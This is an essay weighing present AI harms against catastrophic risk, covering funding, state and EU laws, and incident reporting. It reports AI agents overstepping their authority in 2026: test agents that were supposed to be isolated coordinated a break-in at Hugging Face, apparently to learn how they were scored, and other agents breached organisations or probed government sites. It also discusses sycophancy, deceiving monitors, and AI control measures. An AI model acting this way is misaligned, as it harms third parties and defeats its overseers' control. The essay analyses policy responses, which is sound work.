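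Biased hiring software mostly needs its own remedies. Suppose a company trains a program on records of its past employees, most of whom were men, and the program learns to prefer men. Regulators can check whether it scores equally qualified women lower, and rejected applicants can demand an explanation and appeal. These measures would do almost nothing to stop a superintelligence. Safety researchers also worry about the underlying fault, a measure that doesn't match the designers' aim. But an employer can find and correct the error, whereas the fear about superintelligence is that there might be no chance to correct the first serious mistake.

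Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found weak evidence of this gap between shared concern and shared remedies. Papers that engaged with the other field or combined the two fields' ideas mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than the rest did (42–50% versus 35%), but mentioned techniques for reducing unfairness less often (18–25% versus 30%). Chance could explain these differences.

**Chatbots that flatter users** pose both present and future risks, and some remedies would address both. The ethics field lists emotional over-reliance on AI among its risks, and the safety field lists *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI to tell people what they want to hear. These can be parts of the same problem. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Today, a flattering chatbot may encourage someone to believe a delusion or stop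 taking a medicine. In future, a much more capable system with the same tendency might tell its developers that it was safe because that was what they wanted to hear.

Training systems to prioritize accuracy over approval would help with both present and future concerns. Developers can test for this by asking the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and checking whether the answer changes. Other remedies, such as limits on how companion apps encourage lonely people to keep talking, mainly address present harms. When to correct someone is also a question of values, since a grieving person may not want every belief corrected. The two research fields overlap most directly on questions like this. About 31% of the papers that bridge them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers.

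**Help with biological weapons** is nearly the reverse of the hiring case. In 2022 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen called it speculative that AI would help people design dangerous pathogens, though they pointed to AI's success in predicting protein structures. Kasirzadeh cites a drug company's demonstration that software for discovering medicines could also suggest highly toxic chemicals. The obvious remedies are to restrict access to dangerous capabilities and to strengthen the bodies that police such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, had a budget of $1.4 million a year, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant, according to figures from Ord that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite.

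Better vaccines and disease monitoring would also protect people from ordinary epidemics, but none of these measures would help someone an algorithm had wrongly accused of fraud. The danger requires only an AI as skilled as a good biologist, not a superintelligence.

**Agents that exceed their authority** are part of both present harms and the risk of future catastrophe, and they caused harm in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably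 carried it out.

At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authority.

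In these incidents, agents pursued a task by means that nobody had authorised, in systems that belonged to other people. This doesn't show that AI is seeking to rule the world, since human error contributed to some of the incidents and pursuing a good score is far from pursuing power. But the incidents do count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard, because one of the leading developers took days to recognise its own agents' work.

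Developers can give agents less access, isolate tests properly, and monitor agents closely enough to stop them quickly. Governments can make developers pay for damage their agents cause. These measures would protect companies like Hugging Face now and reduce the danger from more capable agents later. They might fail against a superintelligence that could deceive its monitors, so the overlap between preventing present harms and preventing future catastrophe is strongest while AI stays near the level of human experts.

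### Where the line falls

Present harms and future catastrophe are most clearly separate problems when considered as questions of fact and value. Evidence that hiring software is biased is of very little use in estimating the chance of extinction, and a person's judgement of today's AI should not determine their judgement of superintelligence. What victims of discrimination or false accusations are owed does not depend on any forecast.

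Present harms and future catastrophe are harder to separate when the question is who controls AI and how. The same few companies build most of the leading systems, decide how carefully to test them, and have the same commercial reasons to hurry. A rule that held them responsible for unauthorised break-ins would serve both concerns, even if the people who hold those concerns disagreed completely about how capable AI can become.

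The overlap has also grown as AI has become more capable. In 2019 a program that sorted job applications had little in common with the imagined paper-clip machine, and different people could study each without missing much. By 2026 one company's general-purpose models could comfort a lonely user, help a scientist and break into another company's computers. If capabilities keep rising, present harms will increasingly come from failures to control AI.

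## Does attention to one kind of risk take it from the other?

In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared talk of doomsday to a magician's trick that draws attention away from the real issues.

Many others made the same complaint. Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, wanted research and policy to stay focused on not using the technology to hurt people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* added environmental damage to the neglected harms, citing an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. Jecker and colleagues offered a psychological explanation, arguing that doom attracts so much interest that privacy hazards, misinformation and the loss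 of creative work seem trivial beside it. Experts had already voiced this worry before ChatGPT's release, in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*.

Some of these critics were really arguing about priorities. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, argues that runaway AI would need a scientific advance that nobody can predict, whereas people can start reducing inequality and abuses of power now. That could be right even if nobody had been distracted. The distraction claim is a causal one, that attention to extinction reduces something present harms would otherwise receive.

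Attention could mean public concern, research funding, talent or legislative time, and some of these are easier to share between risks than others. A voter can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee with time for only one bill has to choose between them. In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that talk of hypothetical harms was diverting two of the scarcer resources, money and legislators' attention.

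### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price thought the editors had overlooked a basic rule of safety. Price (2023) writes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be much worse. Criminal courts instead risk acquitting the guilty, because they most want to avoid convicting the innocent.

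Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned the night before the launch in 1986 that cold weather could make the seals on its boosters fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of a danger to the whole species. The median sceptic in the 2023 forecasting experiment put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12%, which is 12,000 times higher, though the aviation figure is per flight and the sceptic's covers most of a century.

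One objection is that a big enough imagined disaster would then justify stopping anything. Price accepts the general point but replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. He adds that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss the concern with the certainty such high stakes demand.

Price makes a convincing case against *ignoring* existential risk. But many risks would meet his low threshold, and his rule doesn't determine how a funder should divide its money among them. He acknowledges that time and money are finite, and recommends that people work on both kinds of risk together. Whether attention to one has taken attention from the other is a factual question, and there is some direct evidence, at least on public concern.

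### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people on Prolific, an online survey platform. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

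As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted *p*-value |
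|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *p*-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few would fall below 0.05 by chance.

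Six of the seven changes go against the distraction claim, though only one of them is distinguishable from chance. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, isn't small and only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which had more people and asked each of them about every kind of outcome. The article's title is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports, but in the text Hoes and Gilardi more carefully report no *consistent* sign of distraction. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

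Hoes called talk of extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so she does not seem to have wanted to defend it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects to the phrase but points out that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite finding. The commentary accepts that one worry sometimes crowds out another, but treats this as the exception.

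A survey of students, published by AI Safety Fundamentals, found that drawing their attention to AI safety made them more supportive of solving the problems of AI ethics. Students who worried about one also tended to worry about the other. Students are an unusual group, so these results may not apply to other people, and the second finding may only mean that some people are more prone to worry.

These results only show what people say shortly after reading something. Rating scales also don't force anyone to choose between risks. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a newspaper that leads with extinction has to put the story about biased software on another page. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage, and the participants were members of the public rather than legislators, who hear from lobbyists and have to decide what to leave out. According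 to the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones, and that limited claim seems about right.

Google search data cover a longer period. Searches for algorithmic bias and for several prominent critics of AI companies rose in the months after the burst of coverage of extinction risk in spring 2023. But interest in AI was rising generally, and these searches might have risen faster without that coverage.

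### Money

The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna wrote in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) that the two kinds of work drew on two growing pools of funding that hardly overlapped. The main donors to long-term safety cared specifically about advanced AI, so they would have been unlikely to fund work on existing systems instead. She thought media attention was the real problem, and would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence altogether.

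Both pies have grown since then, but not equally.

| Source of money | Main concern | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | Catastrophic risk | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Twelve other funders of AI safety | Mostly catastrophic risk | About $157 million in 2025, about $850 million expected in 2026 |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations | Mostly present-day harms | $500 million over five years from autumn 2025 |
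| OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund | Help for local charities and communities | $50 million for 2026 |

The first row comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and excludes its separate spending on biosecurity. The second adds up estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026); some are guesses, and a few count the same money twice. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes the coalition and lists its priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security.

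Spread evenly, the coalition's money comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026. The coalition has also committed its money more slowly. In May 2026, Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reported $8 million in first grants from the coalition's shared fund and another $10 million for an open call, though members also make their own grants. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone.

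So critics are right that at least these philanthropists now put far more money into preventing catastrophe. But the comparison leaves out universities, regulators and companies, which pay for work on privacy, discrimination and employment, often from budgets that aren't labelled as AI spending.

A large gap in funding also doesn't mean that one side took the other's money. Coefficient automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk from AI in its main call for new organisations, so a group that studies biased hiring isn't eligible. If Coefficient's staff stopped worrying about AI, they might well spend more on global health or farm animals, which they also support, so work on extinction may compete for funding with malaria prevention more than with work on bias.

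Talk of extinction also did not drive away the funders of AI ethics. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, when the argument was at its height, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its support for DAIR, which had published the attack on the pause letter, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have begun considering these grants before the letter, but they rule out a sudden collapse in funding.

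Competition is more likely where one organisation pays for both. The OpenAI Foundation expects to spend about $250 million on AI safety in 2026, by Manifund's estimate, and its *Committing to communities* (2026) announced the $50 million for local charities. The foundation presumably has to weigh one against the other. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, has given $450,000 over two years to meetings of scientists on reducing risks from AI, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. So far these overlaps are small compared with the totals.

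### People

The number of skilled people is harder to increase than funding. Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of those working in 2025 did technical research. These figures are partly guesses based on organisations' websites and may miss many staff at large companies. There is no comparable count for AI ethics, whose researchers are spread across law, sociology and computer science departments.

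In 2018 Krakovna thought long-term safety was drawing a negligible number of researchers away from other work, because the field was tiny and because she expected someone who cared mainly about social justice to choose algorithmic bias anyway. The second reason is still somewhat persuasive, but the first is weaker now. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

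AI ethics loses a good deal if new safety researchers come from research on fairness, but nothing if they come from software companies. Co-authorship records can't show which is the case. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* maps co-authorship because it shows real collaboration better than citations do. But in those records, a student who chose alignment over studying discrimination would look just like one who had never considered anything else. A survey asking new safety researchers what they would otherwise have done would be inexpensive and much more useful.

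### Legislative time

Politicians have often dealt with both concerns together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued after months of public argument about extinction, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for hiring software and for the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025 California's legislators passed laws on frontier models and companion chatbots in the same session.

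The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Of its four round tables on risk, three dealt with subjects connected to existential risk and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that countries could handle bias and job losses better at home or in existing international talks. That division is reasonable if countries do the work at home.

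This is weak evidence against the distraction claim, because a legislature that passes two laws might have passed a stronger version of one if it had left the other alone. Politicians may also find a frontier law attractive because it affects only a handful of companies, and then feel that they have dealt with AI. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare hearings, staff time and amendments across many legislatures, not just the laws they passed, and measure how much each legislature had heard about extinction.

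### Do present harms delay preparation for catastrophe?

Some people who fear superintelligence have the opposite complaint. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) warn that making advanced AI safe may take longer than building it, so waiting until the danger is plain would be like buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. They criticise postponement but don't blame people who work on present harms. They say the scarcity in this debate is only apparent, and that building safe machines would help with many of the problems sceptics prioritise.

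Anyone who claims that work on present harms takes attention from future risks needs the same kind of evidence as critics who claim that doomsday talk distracts from present harms. The funding record doesn't support the first claim, since Coefficient's yearly commitments to AI safety grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other foundations were setting up Humanity AI. Neither side has evidence about talent or legislative time.

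The limited evidence on public concern points the other way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They say warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the scenario to their own lives. Some of these researchers work for campaigning organisations, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work, which is also a reason to want an accurate answer.

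The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, now works on both kinds of risk. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions. The institute also funds online videos and other media about AI replacing workers and about people losing control of AI.

This approach could still fail to prepare anyone for catastrophe. People who are angry about lost jobs may demand retraining and unemployment pay, which would not help control a superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues can show that a message raises people's concern, but campaigners also need to know which policies those people would then support.

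The two complaints differ in whether a delay can be made up. If attention to extinction delays a law on biased hiring, legislators can still pass it later, though that won't help the people rejected in the meantime. But if attention to present harms delays preparation for superintelligence, there may be no later chance to prepare. Price's rule therefore gives a reason to look harder for the second kind of delay, but no reason to think it is more likely to be happening.

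## Which policies are worth having whatever the ceiling turns out to be?

Ruth and Omar, who had the same values but assumed different ceilings, reached opposite verdicts on whether to develop AI. They could still vote for the same law without first agreeing about superintelligence. Ruth might want independent inspectors to test AI systems because banks and hospitals already use faulty ones, and Omar might want the same inspectors because he fears what the next few models will be able to do.

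The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species even though some value nature for its own sake and others hope the species will yield a medicine. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), the AI governance researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose that people with near-term and long-term concerns about AI should cooperate in the same way.

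They think this approach suits disputes in which people urgently need to act but can't settle the underlying disagreement in time. AI seems to meet both conditions. In the 2023 forecasting experiment, the two groups' forecasts still differed more than a hundredfold after eight weeks of argument, and by 2026 AI agents were breaking into real organisations.

Stix and Maas also acknowledge the weaknesses of such agreements. The agreements are brittle, because people who support a measure for different reasons may stop agreeing when circumstances change, and they are a stopgap, because they leave the original disagreement unresolved. People can also agree on a principle too vague to commit them to anything, as when almost everyone says they want AI to be "safe and fair". Ruth and Omar both want audits, but once someone drafts the law, Ruth may want auditors to check whether hiring software is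 accurate, while Omar may want them to check whether a model is hiding its abilities and to block its release if it is.

Something like this happened in Congress in 2026. In July the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the largest AI developers that would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a new version that would let stronger state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The two had agreed on a federal bill, but not on how much power the states should keep.

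### Six measures both sides support

The last six points of the joint essay by the *AI 2027* forecasters and the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor move from forecasts to policy. Each measure would be useful whether the ceiling is high or low, though often in different ways.

| Measure | If AI stays near today's level | If AI goes far beyond people |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, plus controls that work without it | Chatbots mislead users less, and agents stay within their instructions more often | Success could decide whether people keep control, and the other controls might buy time |
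| No autonomous control of critical systems | An unreliable program cannot cut off a city's power by mistake | A misaligned system loses an easy route to power, though it might find another |
| Transparency, audits and reporting | Customers and courts learn which products fail | Outsiders may learn of a dangerous ability before it does harm |
| Expertise within government | Agencies buy AI more wisely and enforce existing laws better | Officials can recognise an emergency and coordinate the response |
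| Diffusion of AI through the economy | People get the benefits sooner and discover the faults | Defenders have better tools, but society depends more on AI |
| No secret intelligence explosion | Reports on AI research turn out to be dull | Governments have some warning and a chance to act |

On alignment, both sides want research into reading a model's written reasoning, examining the computation inside it, and supervising systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. They also agree, as Asterisk reports, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other kinds of control to manage the effects of AI. The forecasters agree about weaker systems, but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. So both would fund the same research today, but only the forecasters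 are likely to insist that it succeed before anyone builds strong AGI.

The rule about critical systems covers nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. The forecasters are more afraid of AI, but they are also more willing to imagine trusting it. They say it may make sense to hand over important decisions one day, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain one of the main jobs left for people. Both sides can support a ban on handing control to *current* systems, but a permanent ban might divide them.

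The word "autonomous" also needs a careful definition. An official who approves an AI recommendation every two seconds is formally in charge but has no real control. The Dutch officials who accused families of fraud had the legal power to overrule the faulty risk profiles, but they trusted the profiles. A useful rule would therefore have to give officials enough time, information and authority to reject the AI's recommendations.

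To improve transparency, the essay recommends that independent auditors evaluate systems during training as well as at the end, and that developers explain in detail why they believe a system is safe. It also recommends stronger legal protection for employees who report problems and for outside researchers who test AI. These measures are useful whether the ceiling is high or low, because nobody has to predict which danger an auditor will find.

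Government expertise matters partly because AI companies cannot put every defence in place. If a model became good at finding weaknesses in water systems, somebody would have to warn the water companies, and the companies would have to make the repairs. A government might need the same experts to judge whether a welfare office should buy a program that detects fraud.

Of the six policies, diffusion is the least certain to be worth having whatever the ceiling turns out to be. People who use AI learn its strengths and weaknesses, and companies can use it to defend against attackers. The essay adds that nobody should be "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". But sales of today's products help pay for the next models, and a dangerous system would be harder to switch off if the economy depended on AI. Someone with Omar's beliefs could reasonably accept AI in hospitals and still worry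 about how quickly the whole economy was adopting it.

Finally, both sides want AI companies that plan to automate their own research to tell the public promptly about new capabilities, safety incidents, the rules they try to build into their models, and the methods they use to control those models. The two sides disagree about whether automating research could set off an intelligence explosion, but they agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. If there is no explosion, the companies will have done some extra paperwork and perhaps given away a few trade secrets.

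### Laws that already cover both

The European Union's AI Act covers both present and future concerns. It lists high-risk uses of AI, including selecting job applicants, deciding who gets credit or welfare, and helping the police. Developers of software for these uses must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

Other parts of the Act cover general-purpose models, with the strictest duties applying to those with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

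The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

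In Europe, the rules for the most powerful models are in force, while many of the rules for present-day harms are still to come. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would need were not ready, so the delay does not clearly support the complaint that concern about catastrophe crowds out everything else.

The United States still has no federal law of this kind. In September 2026 President Trump said technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Most of the binding rules come from the states.

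| Law | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Makes frontier developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risk and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state approve independent organisations to audit AI, which companies can choose to use | Signed in September 2026, with the approval criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
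| New York RAISE Act | Resembles SB 53, with faster incident reports and compulsory registration for large developers | Final version signed in March 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Resembles SB 53, with independent audits as well | In force from the start of 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people | Signed on 30 September 2026 |

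SB 53 works mainly through disclosure, and the state does not decide whether a model is safe enough. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, a developer's safety framework must follow national and international standards, include independent assessments, and explain how the company protects unreleased models from theft. Before releasing a model, the developer must also publish its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of tests for catastrophic risk.

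The RAISE Act covers the same ground, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that promises a test and skips it breaks the law. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws.

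The two laws also go some way towards preventing a secret intelligence explosion, though the joint essay asked for more. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models, including unreleased ones. These summaries are confidential, so officials may get a warning that the public does not.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes audits as Illinois's main addition. California chose a weaker method. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that SB 813 does not require any company to have an audit, but makes an audit by an approved organisation "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if somebody sues over harm from a model. Companies that expect lawsuits therefore have a reason to pay for one. However, a lenient audit could protect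 a careless company in court.

A companion law, AB 1405, is meant to prevent conflicts of interest among auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors cannot check their own earlier work, or assign an audit to someone who was in charge of the same matter at the audited company within the previous 12 months. The rules apply to audits under any state AI law, so one profession could learn to inspect both hiring software and frontier models. AB 1405 may come closest of these provisions to the shared institution that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh hoped for.

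SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, addresses a present harm by barring employers from firing someone on the basis of an automated score alone. Related laws ban employers from using biometric data to predict workers' emotions and require written notice when AI causes mass layoffs. SB 947 would do little to stop a superintelligence, but its value could depend on how capable AI becomes. The law prevents unfair dismissals if AI stays unreliable, but the human decision may become a formality if AI becomes a better judge than most managers. In that case, the layoff notices would still provide a useful record of how fast AI was replacing workers.

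Legislatures can also cut back laws on present harms after passing them. Colorado adopted a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued over it. The state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the new version as based on notices, and quotes a privacy group's complaint that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

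### How incident reporting works

Of these measures, incident reporting may be the most clearly worth having wherever the ceiling is, because both sides need to know what is going wrong. New York's version shows how such reporting works and what it misses.

From January 2027, New York requires any developer of a frontier model to report a *critical safety incident* to a new office within the state's financial regulator. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives the developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for an ordinary report, which goes to its Office of Emergency Services.

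The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. Because the developer can amend the report later, it has no good reason to wait for a full investigation before filing. Members of the public can file reports too.

The definition of an incident is much narrower than the name suggests. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) lists four kinds:

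- Someone gains access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

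If the law had been in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack, even though it was one of the most alarming AI incidents of the year and the law is meant for such events. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so any report would have been due by 23 July. No known injury resulted, so the attack would not count as a loss of control, and the damage seems to have been far below the billion dollars that would make it a catastrophe. The only remaining ground for a report would have been deception. The agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages while they were supposed to be isolated, but a company lawyer could argue that they were evading a restriction without deceiving anyone.

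California officials seem to have noticed the same problem. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, mentions AI agents that had defeated their companies' security measures and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. In it, the state asked experts to consider extending incident reports to loss of control. In November, the experts recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, so a company can be sued over an event it may not have had to report.

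New York's definition leaves out even more present-day harm. If a chatbot acting without supervision cheated 10,000 pensioners out of $5,000 each, the $50 million total would be a twentieth of the amount that counts as a catastrophe. Biased hiring software does not count. The EU AI Act's broader definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the maker of a high-risk hiring program that discriminated against women would have to report the discrimination to a national regulator.

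A single form could cover all three dangers, because an investigator would ask similar questions about each. The following cases are invented.

| What the record contains | Fraud | Discrimination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's job | Answer a bank's customers | Rank job applicants | Test a company's own network |
| What it did | Gave a caller's savings to an impostor | Ranked women below equally qualified men | Broke into a supplier's network |
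| Who noticed | The customer | A rejected applicant | The supplier |
| How long it took | Two days | Eleven months | Four days |
| What others could do with the record | Other banks block the same trick | Regulators check other employers with the same program | Other developers close the same gap |

The benefit comes from combining many records. One rejected applicant cannot tell whether bias was the reason, but complaints from applicants to 40 employers that use the same program would be hard to explain any other way. If the records also showed that victims usually noticed the problem before the developer, as Hugging Face did, a regulator would have good reason to demand better monitoring of every kind of system.

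Someone who worries about catastrophe would also want to record events that did no damage. An agent that guesses a colleague's password to finish a spreadsheet may have hurt nobody, but a more capable agent could similarly break into the systems that run a power grid. A reporting threshold based on deaths or dollars excludes the cases that would give the earliest warning. A regulator could ask for a few lines about such near misses and require a full report only for serious harm, so that important cases would not get lost among trivial ones.

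Secrecy is harder to get right. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom-of-information law. This may make companies franker, and it avoids publishing details that could help others repeat an attack. But the office will publish only anonymous, combined information, once a year from 2028, which a bank could not use to stop a fraud in progress. The office may pass reports to other government bodies, which could get a warning out faster, but the law does not require it to.

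If AI became far more capable than people, incident reports would help much less, because developers can report only what they notice. Reporting is therefore most useful at levels of ability below superintelligence, where failures are still small enough to survive and study.

### Too weak, or too costly?

Some people who fear superintelligence think all of this is far too little. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #63* described SB 53 as a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The RAISE Act's penalties are also small. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum for the main violations at $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $3 million is about 80 minutes of revenue.

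Timing is a more serious problem. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argues that AI might start doing essentially all the work of developing its successors as early as summer 2027, and that progress might then become two to 20 times as fast. He thinks governments have three to six months to prepare, or nine at the most. On that schedule, New York's first yearly report and California's deadline for registering auditors would both come too late.

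His dates are much earlier than most forecasts, and the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggested that AI's self-improvement was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. But someone who thought there was even a 10% chance that he was right would have reason to speed up the cheaper measures. California has already brought forward some of its audit deadlines by about a year.

Audits may also be weaker in practice than on paper. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of the testing group METR said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to keep getting work. The state's experts suggested that officials, rather than AI companies, could assign the auditors. They also want the state to license auditors and require testing throughout a model's development. The plan still needs the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes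 emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The plan also includes emergency shutdowns and limits on self-improving AI, which are much harder to justify to someone who assumes a low ceiling.

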